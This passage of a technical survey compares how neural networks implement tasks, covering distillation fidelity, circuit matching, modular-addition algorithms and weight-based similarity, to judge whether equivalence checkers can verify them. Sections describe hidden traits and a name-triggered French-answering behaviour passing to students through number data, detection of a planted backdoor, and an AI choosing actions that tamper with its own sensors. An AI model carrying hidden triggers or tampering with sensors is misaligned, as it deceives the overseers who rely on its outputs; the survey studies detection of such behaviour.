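The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 exactly when the two models give the same probabilities. E is the average over D, the distribution of training inputs. Developers often add a second term that rewards correct answers.

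This formula includes only the outputs on D, so the loss does not limit what the student does with other inputs. Because the loss is an average, a student can also score well while failing badly on a few rare inputs in D. Nor does the loss depend on how the student computes its outputs. For example, a teacher that computes y + ReLU(x − y) and a student that computes x + ReLU(y − x) both output the larger of x and y.

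| x | y | Teacher's neuron | Student's neuron | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The student's loss is 0 on any distribution, but its one neuron matches the teacher's only when x equals y. A checker could still prove the two networks equal, because the teacher's neuron minus the student's is always x − y. It would have to find that relation itself, since training did not encourage the student to have a convenient one.

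### How often students disagree with their teachers

Most real student models are not equivalent to their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured fidelity, which is how often student and teacher choose the same top answer, as distinct from accuracy. A small network that recognises handwritten digits agreed with a teacher of the same design more than 99 percent of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger network called ResNet-56 agreed with its teacher on less than 80 percent of test images, even though the two had the same design and the researchers had added synthetic training images.

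With a group of five networks as the teacher, the best training recipe reached 86 percent agreement between student and teacher. Students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with this group nearly as much, so a good part of the agreement probably comes from pictures that any competent network gets right.

The students also failed to match their teachers on the training images. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on 79 percent of them after 300 passes through the data and on 83 percent after 5,000. The teacher's own weights were a perfect solution, but training didn't find them. To see how close to the teacher the student had to start, Stanton and colleagues gave it starting weights that mixed the teacher's final weights with random ones. When the teacher's share was 25 percent or less, the student settled on a poor solution. At 37.5 percent, it reached nearly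 100 percent agreement.

The student agreed with the teacher about equally often whether it started from the teacher's initial weights (77.1 percent of test images) or from random weights (77.2 percent). Starting from the teacher's initial weights made the two networks slightly more similar internally, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and compares which inputs each network represents as similar. In the last part of the network, CKA rose from 0.885 to 0.890. Two networks can therefore score almost 0.9 for internal similarity and still give different answers on more than a fifth of the test images.

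Later studies found that fidelity is incomplete, but their results differ on how much it matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between teachers and students of the same design always fell short of 100 percent, but students with higher agreement gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that language-model students resemble their teachers more after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning, but that this resemblance only weakly predicts their performance.

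### Inside GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

Students that do behave like their teachers might still work differently internally. Haskins and Adams compared the language model GPT-2 with its student DistilGPT2 in *Distilled Circuits* (2025), which they extended for journal publication in 2026. GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million weights, and DistilGPT2 has 6 layers and 82 million weights. Each layer in both models contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

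The main task was to continue a list such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." with the next number. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right number minus that of the last number in the list. To find the parts that matter, they replaced the output of one head or MLP at a time with its average over scrambled prompts, and kept the part if this cut the logit difference by at least 20 percent. The parts they kept form what interpretability researchers call a circuit. Each model's circuit alone retained about 80 percent of the logit difference. Without its circuit, the teacher's logit difference fell from 6.12 to −0.28, and the student's fell from 3.75 to −0.31.

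They then matched heads by hand, according to which words each head attends to, and checked the roles with further interventions.

| Role of the head | Teacher (layer, head) | Effect of removal | Student (layer, head) | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice repeated items | 1, 5 | −28% | none found | |
| Detect the numbers | 4, 4 | −33% | 2, 4 | −88% |
| Carry them to the last word | 7, 11 | −42% | 3, 11 | −73% |
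| Find the successor | 9, 1 | −35% | 4, 1 | −78% |

The student lost one of the four roles and depends far more on the heads that perform the other three. Its MLP 4 resembles both MLP 9 and MLP 10 in the teacher, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and appears to perform the functions of both. The teacher's MLP 8, which makes the model more likely to repeat the last number, has no close counterpart in the student, and its absence probably helps the student.

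Each surviving head in the table has the same number within its layer as its counterpart in the teacher. With 12 heads per layer, that would happen by chance about once in 1,728 times. DistilGPT2 probably began as a copy of some of GPT-2's layers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, trace this practice to DistilBERT, a student of the language model BERT made by the same company as DistilGPT2. Haskins and Adams also compared four heads on a second task, working out who received an object. Only one kept its number, and it was also the one that the student had copied almost exactly.

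The other pairs in the study don't isolate the effect of output matching either. DistilBERT was also trained to make its internal states in the last layer resemble the teacher's. Minitron, a 4-billion-weight student of Llama 3.1, was made by removing half of the teacher's layers and training the remaining model further. The correspondences in all three pairs may therefore be left over from copied weights, so they provide little evidence about whether matching outputs would create any.

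### A score for internal alignment

Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic score. Each head or MLP c gets an influence I(c), which is the loss in performance when it is removed, divided by the largest such loss in that model. Each teacher component is then paired with the student component of the same type that has the most similar activations, S. Several teacher components can share a partner. The alignment score is the average over all pairs of

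S × (1 − |I(teacher component) − I(student component)|)

A pair with similarity 0.9 and influences of 0.4 and 0.9 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

On the number task, the score was 0.98 for Llama and Minitron, 0.95 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, and 0.89 for BERT and DistilBERT. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which aren't teacher and student, scored 0.77. Adding noise to a student's activations lowered the score, as expected.

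A high score is still weak evidence of a shared mechanism. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs, and most of them hardly affect the task in either model, so they score well as long as their activations are similar. If the four heads in the table contributed nothing to the score, it would fall by less than 0.03. On the task about who received an object, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.92, although DistilGPT2 on average preferred the wrong answer. The score also depends on the formula. On a sample of 100 prompts, nine versions gave this pair scores between 0.81 and 0.95, though the ranking of the three pairs never changed.

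The bigger problem for a checker is that the similarity measure compares two heads' average activations. A cut point needs a relation that holds on every input, and two heads can have the same average but differ on every prompt. Even when values match closely, the two models may use them differently. The last MLPs of BERT and DistilBERT have a similarity of 0.93, but removing BERT's reduces performance on the number task by 77 percent, while removing DistilBERT's reduces it by 5 percent.

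### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared starting point can also affect behaviour that the training data doesn't cover. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The researchers called this subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

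Cloud's team offered a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to see for small changes. Let both models start from the same weights, and let the teacher's weights then move by a small step Δ. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. A student trained to reproduce that output moves its own weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and Δ is

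Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input at all therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the models start from different weights, the student has a different J and the guarantee disappears.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that a shared starting point is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it helps a great deal but isn't necessary. They trained students on number sequences from models in the Pythia family, and sometimes from the OLMo family. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than every comparison student whose teacher had no preference. It also shows how much those students typically gained over their own comparison student.

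| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

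When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers, student-teacher pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities can carry the preference fairly directly, since the teacher gives animal words higher probability even in text unrelated to animals.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The effect also depends on context. In one of Nief's tests, a student named the wolf 50 percent of the time when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training and 13 percent of the time without them, compared with 9 percent for the untrained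 model.

More complicated behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered 23.5 percent of such prompts in French and none of the prompts with men's names, which tests on number sequences would not have revealed.

### What a common origin says about mechanism

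A shared origin, like compression, gives a checker a reasonable first guess about which neurons to pair, but it doesn't show that the pairs still do the same job. The same is true of circuits after repeated retiming and resynthesis.

Another experiment by Dubiński's team shows how little a transferred behaviour reveals about the steps behind it. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no model could have known beforehand, and then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to unrelated questions. The student explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. The researchers then tuned one fixed vector for the task and added it to the activations of a single layer of the original model. This model explained 39 percent, about the same as the student. On inputs outside the usual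 range, however, the student still explained 29 percent and the model with the added vector only 11 percent, so the two had evidently learned different things despite their similar scores on the usual inputs.

Stanton's results suggest that how close a student starts to its teacher's final weights matters more than whether the two share initial weights. A student that started more than a third of the way towards the teacher's final weights copied the teacher almost perfectly, while sharing only the initial weights did not improve agreement. Two chatbots fine-tuned from one pretrained model are probably nearer to the first case, because they share most of their training.

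### Predicting the teacher from the student's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a method called safe distillation. Suppose a slow model s is trustworthy and a fast model f behaves like it on the training distribution D. Developers would like to run f because running s every time is too slow, but f might go wrong on an unfamiliar input. ARC proposes explaining why f and s agree on D, then using that explanation and f's internal activations to predict what s would have done.

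The proposal relies on a heuristic estimator, G, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Developers would look for arguments Π that make this estimate low:

G( average over x from D of ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² | Π )

For a new input x\*, they would then compute

G( s(x\*) | Π, the activations of f on x\* )

Suppose s outputs the larger of two numbers and f copies the first. On the training distribution D, the first number is never the smaller one, so the two models always agree and the distillation loss is 0. The arguments would be that s picks the larger number, that f copies the first, and that the first is at least as large on D. Given 2 and 5, the reason for the agreement no longer applies, and f outputs 2. If f's activations still contain the 5, the estimator can calculate, without running s, that s would output 5.

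A proof of equivalence is impossible in this example, because f and s aren't equivalent. Safe distillation requires only a small average difference between them on D, whereas an equivalence proof covers every allowed input. The arguments used in safe distillation can also be plausible without being certain. ARC hopes this will keep them short for models too large to verify formally, but it means the estimate can be wrong. ARC does require G to respect proofs, so if an argument proves that a quantity lies between two limits, the estimate must lie between them too. A complete equivalence proof would therefore be one very strong kind of argument.

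When ARC described the proposal, it had no efficient estimator that behaves sensibly. It wanted an estimator whose errors can't be predicted from the arguments the estimator already has, but every attempt to state this condition precisely ran into problems. One obstacle is combining arguments. ARC studied an enormous sum for which a program can easily compute certain partial sums. The natural way to merge two of these partial sums into one estimate is linear regression, but ARC showed that finding the right coefficients can be as hard as 3SAT, a standard version of the satisfiability problem. Another method might work, though ARC suspects that none is both efficient and accurate.

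The approach also needs a way to find the arguments. ARC suggests that training might find them alongside the model's weights, and calls this one of the hardest parts of the approach. An equivalence checker also has to find cut points, but it can discard a bad guess after a SAT solver refutes it, whereas there is no comparable test for a bad explanation without a working estimator.

### Training the student to match internal layers

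Chip designers can restrict a synthesis tool so that its output is easier to check. The equivalent for distillation is to train the student to match the teacher's internal layers as well as its answers. The usual method adds this term to the loss:

L(hidden) = Σᵢ distance( Aᵢ × student layer i, matching teacher layer )

Each Aᵢ is a matrix, trained along with the student, that converts between layers of different sizes. If the distance were 0 on every input, the teacher's layer would be a simple function of the student's and could serve as a cut point. In the earlier example of finding the larger of two numbers, no A achieves this, because the student's neuron is 0 for both (3, 1) and (5, 1), while the teacher's is 2 for the first and 4 for the second. This loss would push the student towards a different neuron.

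Layer matching often makes students more accurate, but that doesn't mean the student's layers correspond to the teacher's. In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) gave three-layer students a 12-layer BERT teacher and matched the layers in several orders, some deliberately senseless. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

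| Layers matched | Student starts from random weights | Student starts from copied layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| In order | 72.5% | 79.7% |
| In reverse | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| In random order | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| All to the teacher's middle layer | 74.0% | 79.4% |

Matching the student's early layers to the teacher's late ones helped almost as much as matching them in order. Yu and colleagues explain that, seen from a student layer, the teacher's layers all lie in roughly the same direction, so matching any of them changes the student in much the same way. Initializing the student with layers copied from the teacher helped far more than matching the layers in order.

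Matching smaller parts gives better evidence of a shared mechanism. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tested Llama 3 models on questions such as which object is in Box C. They paired student and teacher heads whose removal hurt performance by similar amounts, then trained the student to raise the CKA between the heads in each pair. The table shows results for a student with 1 billion weights and a teacher with 8 billion, on prompts not used in training.

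| Student | CKA with paired teacher heads | Attention on the correct object | Correlation of causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Trained on outputs only | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Trained on outputs and paired heads | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The last column compares how much each student head and its partner affect the answer. Training on outputs alone barely changed the internal measures, which is the most direct evidence here that matching outputs doesn't create correspondences by itself. Matching whole layers raised CKA only to 0.45. Pairing heads at random made a larger student less accurate than it was before training, so the choice of partner matters much more for heads than Yu's team found for layers. But the method needs a known circuit in the teacher and a student that can already partly do the task.

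Cut points also have to play the same role in both designs, and Wu and colleagues train for this directly. They run the teacher and the student on one sentence, such as "The water ___ solid", and save the activations at matching places. They then run both on "I ate some ___" with the saved activations swapped in, and train the student to give the same answer as the teacher. This lowered a six-layer student's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts missing words, from 15.7 to 13.5 on held-out text. However, they judged the method by performance on language tasks, not by how often the two models agreed after a swap.

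A checker would need a limit on the mismatch at each layer that holds for every allowed input. None of these experiments measured such a limit, and a CKA of 0.71 over a batch of prompts doesn't provide one. The limit would also have to be very tight. If two matched layers always agree to within 0.01 and each later layer can triple a difference, the guarantee after six more layers is only 0.01 × 3⁶, or about 7.3, which is useless when logits are a few points apart. Matching every layer would help only if the checker could prove that a small mismatch at one layer leads to an equally small one at the next.

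## Two networks trained separately on the same task

Two networks can learn the same task from different random starting weights, with no shared teacher or design. A checker then can't use a shared history to find neurons that might correspond. Comparing the weights directly helps little, because very different weights can produce the same function. The most detailed studies of what such networks have in common use small models that learn to add.

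### Different weights, same function

The two networks in this table each have one input, x, and two ReLU neurons.

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | first + 3 × second |
| B | ReLU(−3x) | ReLU(x/2) | first + 2 × second |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. For example, both output 4 when x = 4 and 6 when x = −2. B is A with its neurons swapped and rescaled. Swapping neurons along with their weights doesn't change the output because the output is a sum. Rescaling doesn't change it either, since ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c, so a smaller outgoing weight can cancel a larger incoming one. But the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights is 0.27, whereas identical lists would have a similarity of 1.

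A checker can undo these changes by scaling every incoming weight to 1 or −1 and then sorting the neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders, but sorting finds the right one without trying them all. This works only if one network is a reordered and rescaled copy of the other, and separately trained networks usually aren't.

Two networks trained separately on modular addition can differ neuron by neuron. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a clock face with p = 12. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on this task with p = 23. Each neuron started with a random mixture of frequencies, and after training its weights followed a cosine wave with one of 11 possible frequencies. For a simplified network, the team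 proved that the frequency with the best starting strength and alignment grows exponentially faster than the others. The first neuron could therefore end up with frequency 3 in one network and frequency 8 in another. The position of each wave also depends on the random start, so a neuron may have no exact match in the other network.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks might also add in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms for addition modulo p. Both place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is the frequency.

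The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

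All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or slice of pizza, the midpoint is in. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the sum. The network can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm has to multiply signals from the two inputs, which a transformer's attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can compute because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

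The table shows both algorithms on an ordinary 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of the sum | Clock score of the correct answer | Angle of the midpoint | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 210°, 180° | 30° | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300°, 90° | 30° | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | 270°, 90° | 0° | 1 | none | 0 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 300°, 120° | 60° | 1 | none | 0 |

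The pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, for which some pairs are nearly opposite but none are exactly opposite. One of their pizza networks was 32.8 percent accurate with a single circle, 91.4 percent with three and 100 percent with all its circles. A clock network needed only three circles to reach 100 percent.

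Training rewards a network for giving the correct answer the highest score, and both algorithms do this. The extra factor in the pizza score is the same for every c, so on a single circle it changes the scores but not their order, unless it is 0. Two such networks can therefore be top-class equivalent but not equivalent within a small tolerance.

With p = 59, a checker can prove that the two networks always give the same answer by trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs, even if the networks have no internal similarity. For much larger numbers, the proof would have to rely on some relation between the networks. If both use the same frequency, the midpoint determines the angle of the sum, except at the centre. But the angle of the sum doesn't determine the midpoint, because it contains no information about a − b, so by Goldberg's definition the similarity holds in only one direction.

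### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each number's position on its circle. It is the average cosine similarity between the two responses. Since the pizza algorithm adds the two positions, it should score close to 1.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It is the typical spread of that score among pairs (a, b) with the same a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. A pizza network's score depends on a − b, so its distance irrelevance should be low.

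| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza (constant attention) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Clock (ordinary attention) | 0.33 | 0.85 |

When the researchers gradually increased attention strength, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

Many networks appeared to use neither algorithm. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 percent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong's team did not work out how those networks added.

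How well a formula fits a network's scores can be a misleading guide to which algorithm the network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from the clock and pizza algorithms. Each algorithm's formulas explained 81 percent of the variation in the other's scores. A researcher who tried only one algorithm could easily conclude that the network used it, even if it used the other.

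### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that clocks and pizzas are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a trained network, each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers, though only approximately, and the correct answer is the one that fits all the frequencies.

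The team also proved that a network needs few frequencies. By their formula, if p = 59, four frequencies chosen at random have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.4 over every other answer. If p is 100 times larger, eight frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving it a lead of more than 0.8. In experiments with clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of p.

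This treats the algorithms as one by ignoring how a network combines its two inputs, the step Zhong's team used to tell them apart. McCracken's team compares the two algorithms to a search program that can store its data in a list or a queue. Whether the programs count as "the same" depends on how much detail matters, and an equivalence proof may need that detail.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally. They took the two example networks that Zhong's team had published and grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency. Within each group, two numbers explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the neurons' inputs. In both networks, those two numbers formed the same disc of midpoints, the pizza representation.

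They then trained hundreds of networks of each type. On one statistical measure of where neurons respond most strongly, networks with constant and ordinary attention differed by only 0.02 to 0.03. Both differed by about 0.2 from networks that receive the two numbers separately instead of adding them first. But the two kinds of attention differed in gradient symmetricity by 0.78 on the same statistic. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also responded directly to a + b. The networks' mechanisms are therefore more alike than Zhong's team thought, but not identical.

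Sager's networks had no attention and received the two numbers separately, yet their distance irrelevance was at least 0.97, which Zhong's test classifies as clock. The test can therefore classify a network as a clock even if the network doesn't use attention to multiply.

The same algorithm can also use different numbers of neurons. Sager's team found that with ordinary training, the first layer had the equivalent of about 154 active neurons out of 256. When they rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron, the number rose to 254. Tests of the algorithm gave the same result for both kinds of network. A checker that required a one-to-one match between neurons would fail on such a pair.

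General similarity measures such as CKA are also hard to interpret here. Sager's ordinary networks all used the same algorithm, but when they started from different random weights, their average CKA with one another was only 0.59. Stanton's student and teacher, described in the previous section, scored much higher but still often made different predictions. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but neither supports using CKA alone to decide whether two networks share a mechanism. CKA also gives only a score and doesn't identify candidate pairs for a proof.

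Grouping neurons by frequency is more promising. If two networks use the same frequency, a checker could pair the groups and try to prove a relation between the two numbers that summarise each one. It would still have to bound the remaining variation of up to 1 percent. The networks may also have no frequency in common, which would happen about 53 percent of the time if each used four chosen at random from the 29 available for p = 59. Another option is to compare each network with the definition of addition, as algebraic verifiers do for multipliers. Researchers have tried this on small transformers.

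### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They call a readable description of how a network does a task an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To allow small differences, they require only that every implementation of either interpretation be less than a tolerance ε away from the nearest implementation of the other.

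Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm samples some:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Test whether each network's internal representations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Count 1 if they are and 0 if not.
3. Do this for both networks in each of n rounds, and add the 2n results to get s.

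The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If their interpretations are completely different, the variant is always closer, so s is 2n and the score is 0. A variant that is closer 75 percent of the time gives a score of 0.5. The program measures distance by finding the best linear conversion between the two sets of representations, in both directions, and taking the remaining error.

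Sun and Toneva tested congruity on the 600 permutation-detecting transformers from the first section. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored only 0.01. Congruity can therefore also indicate how different two algorithms are, at least in hand-built networks.

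The method becomes uninformative when an interpretation can be implemented in very different ways. Sun and Toneva proved that similar representations limit how far apart two interpretations can be, but the limit also depends on how much the implementations of each interpretation vary. "Gives the right answer" is an interpretation that fits every accurate network. Its implementations can differ enormously, so we learn very little from finding that two of them have similar representations.

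The method also requires someone to know which parts of each network matter for the task, and its result depends on the chosen inputs. Congruity is only a score, but the linear conversions used to calculate it could give a checker candidate relations between layers. The checker would still have to bound the error in these relations, because they come from a sample of inputs.

### Do separately trained language models share features?

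Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models. The models had to add the right name to the end of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this, while Pythia models of all sizes use another.

Congruity scores showed broadly the same pattern, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Models trained separately at different sizes can therefore share a mechanism, even though equally capable models from another family use a different one. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium were more similar than expected, as were Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small, for reasons that remain unclear.

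This evidence comes from one narrow task and 200 sentences. Models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which may explain much of their similarity. The comparison can't show whether two models represent most other concepts in the same way.

Some features from the small addition networks also appear in a large language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B adds using several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model uses them for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This suggests that circular features aren't peculiar to tiny networks. But the finding concerns a single model, so it doesn't show that other language models have matching circles. A checker would have to find the circles in both models before using them as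 candidates.

### Comparing networks by their weights alone

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid choosing sample inputs by using networks that multiply signals instead of applying a ReLU. Each hidden neuron in such a network computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, so the output is a polynomial. Tensor similarity compares the coefficients of the two polynomials, which it treats as tensors A and B:

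similarity = ⟨A, MB⟩ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

This is a cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. M determines how much each coefficient counts, both in the numerator and in the lengths ‖A‖ and ‖B‖. With the team's choice of M, the numerator equals the average agreement between the two networks' outputs on random inputs from a normal distribution, but the program can compute it without running the networks.

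The score doesn't change if we reorder or rescale neurons, swap the two sums that a neuron multiplies, or change the coordinates that one layer uses to pass information to the next. Two networks with different numbers of neurons can also have a similarity of 1 if they compute the same polynomial. For example, one could compute xy with a single neuron, and the other could use two neurons to compute it as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

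A tensor similarity score of 1 means that the two networks' functions are equal up to a positive factor, even if their steps differ. For one-layer models the converse also holds, so tensor similarity, calculated exactly, can be used like a BDD to check equivalence without any candidate pairs.

The test is weaker for deeper models. Removing every symmetry would require the full tensor, which is too large to build, so the program works one layer at a time. Suppose one two-layer network computes (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another computes (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). Both multiply the same four numbers, but their first layers have no products in common, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still guarantees equivalence up to a factor, but a low score no longer rules it out.

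The researchers used tensor similarity to follow a one-layer network as it learned modular addition with p = 113. The network first memorised its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, learned to add numbers it hadn't seen, a pattern known as grokking. The researchers compared saved versions of the network and found three stages: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept changing after its test accuracy jumped, as it settled on its final frequencies.

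They also trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner of an image. This hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, worked 96 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary test images was still 81 percent. The table shows how clearly each measure separated versions saved before and after the change. The gap is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

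| What the researchers compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights, directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the answer "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best when the researchers already knew the trigger, but barely detected the change when they did not. Tensor similarity detected the change without using any images, and comparing each answer separately showed that "9" had changed most.

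These experiments mostly compared saved versions from a single training run, which is easier than comparing networks trained separately. In one exception, the team used a network with a different random start to isolate the weight changes associated with learning the digit 9. Comparing the original network with those changes gave much the same pattern as comparing it with its own earlier versions.

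The method's main restriction is that it doesn't work on networks that use ReLUs or on ordinary transformers, whose attention uses softmax. The largest language model tested had two attention layers and about 2.9 million weights. When the team presented the method online, a reader objected that most possible inputs to a language model are random strings, so behaviour on meaningless text would dominate the score. One of the researchers replied that detecting differences on such text was an advantage, and that users could choose M to match the data they care about.

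### Can different mechanisms always be told apart?

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, asks a related question in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* If one system can give the same output for two different reasons, is there always an efficient way to tell which reason applies to a given input?

The main example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, a program picks a random number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561.

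A better test can show that 561 is not prime. If n is prime, the only square roots of 1 in arithmetic modulo n are 1 and −1. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves remainder 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Fermat test never checks that intermediate value. An equivalence checker that had both tests could show that they differ just by finding 561. Christiano is concerned about a situation in which nobody has found the better test.

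This matters in practice for an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show. It might predict a picture of smiling people either because the people will be happy or because someone will have tampered with the camera. If no efficient test can tell the two cases apart, studying the system's internals won't help, however well researchers understand them.

Christiano had no example of clearly different mechanisms that all known efficient tests fail to distinguish. He still gave only about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A statement about all possible computations would have consequences throughout mathematics, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence when "different mechanisms" has no precise definition. People also used the Fermat test for centuries before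 finding efficient tests without its false positives.

One reader replied that this is just a gap in the system's knowledge, which better training data could fix. Christiano answered that a system can exploit a difference it doesn't recognise. If it searches for numbers that pass the Fermat test and have some other property, it may produce a Carmichael number when that property is rare among primes. Similarly, it could search for actions with good predicted sensor readings and choose one that involves tampering.

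Another reader pointed out that an efficient test might exist without anyone having a general method for finding it. For example, good primality tests exist, but there is no obvious way to derive them from the Fermat test. ARC would need a general method to apply the idea to trained models. If ARC can't find one, Christiano suggests making sensors so hard to tamper with that doing the intended task is easier than tampering.

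## A small transformer and the algorithm said to explain it

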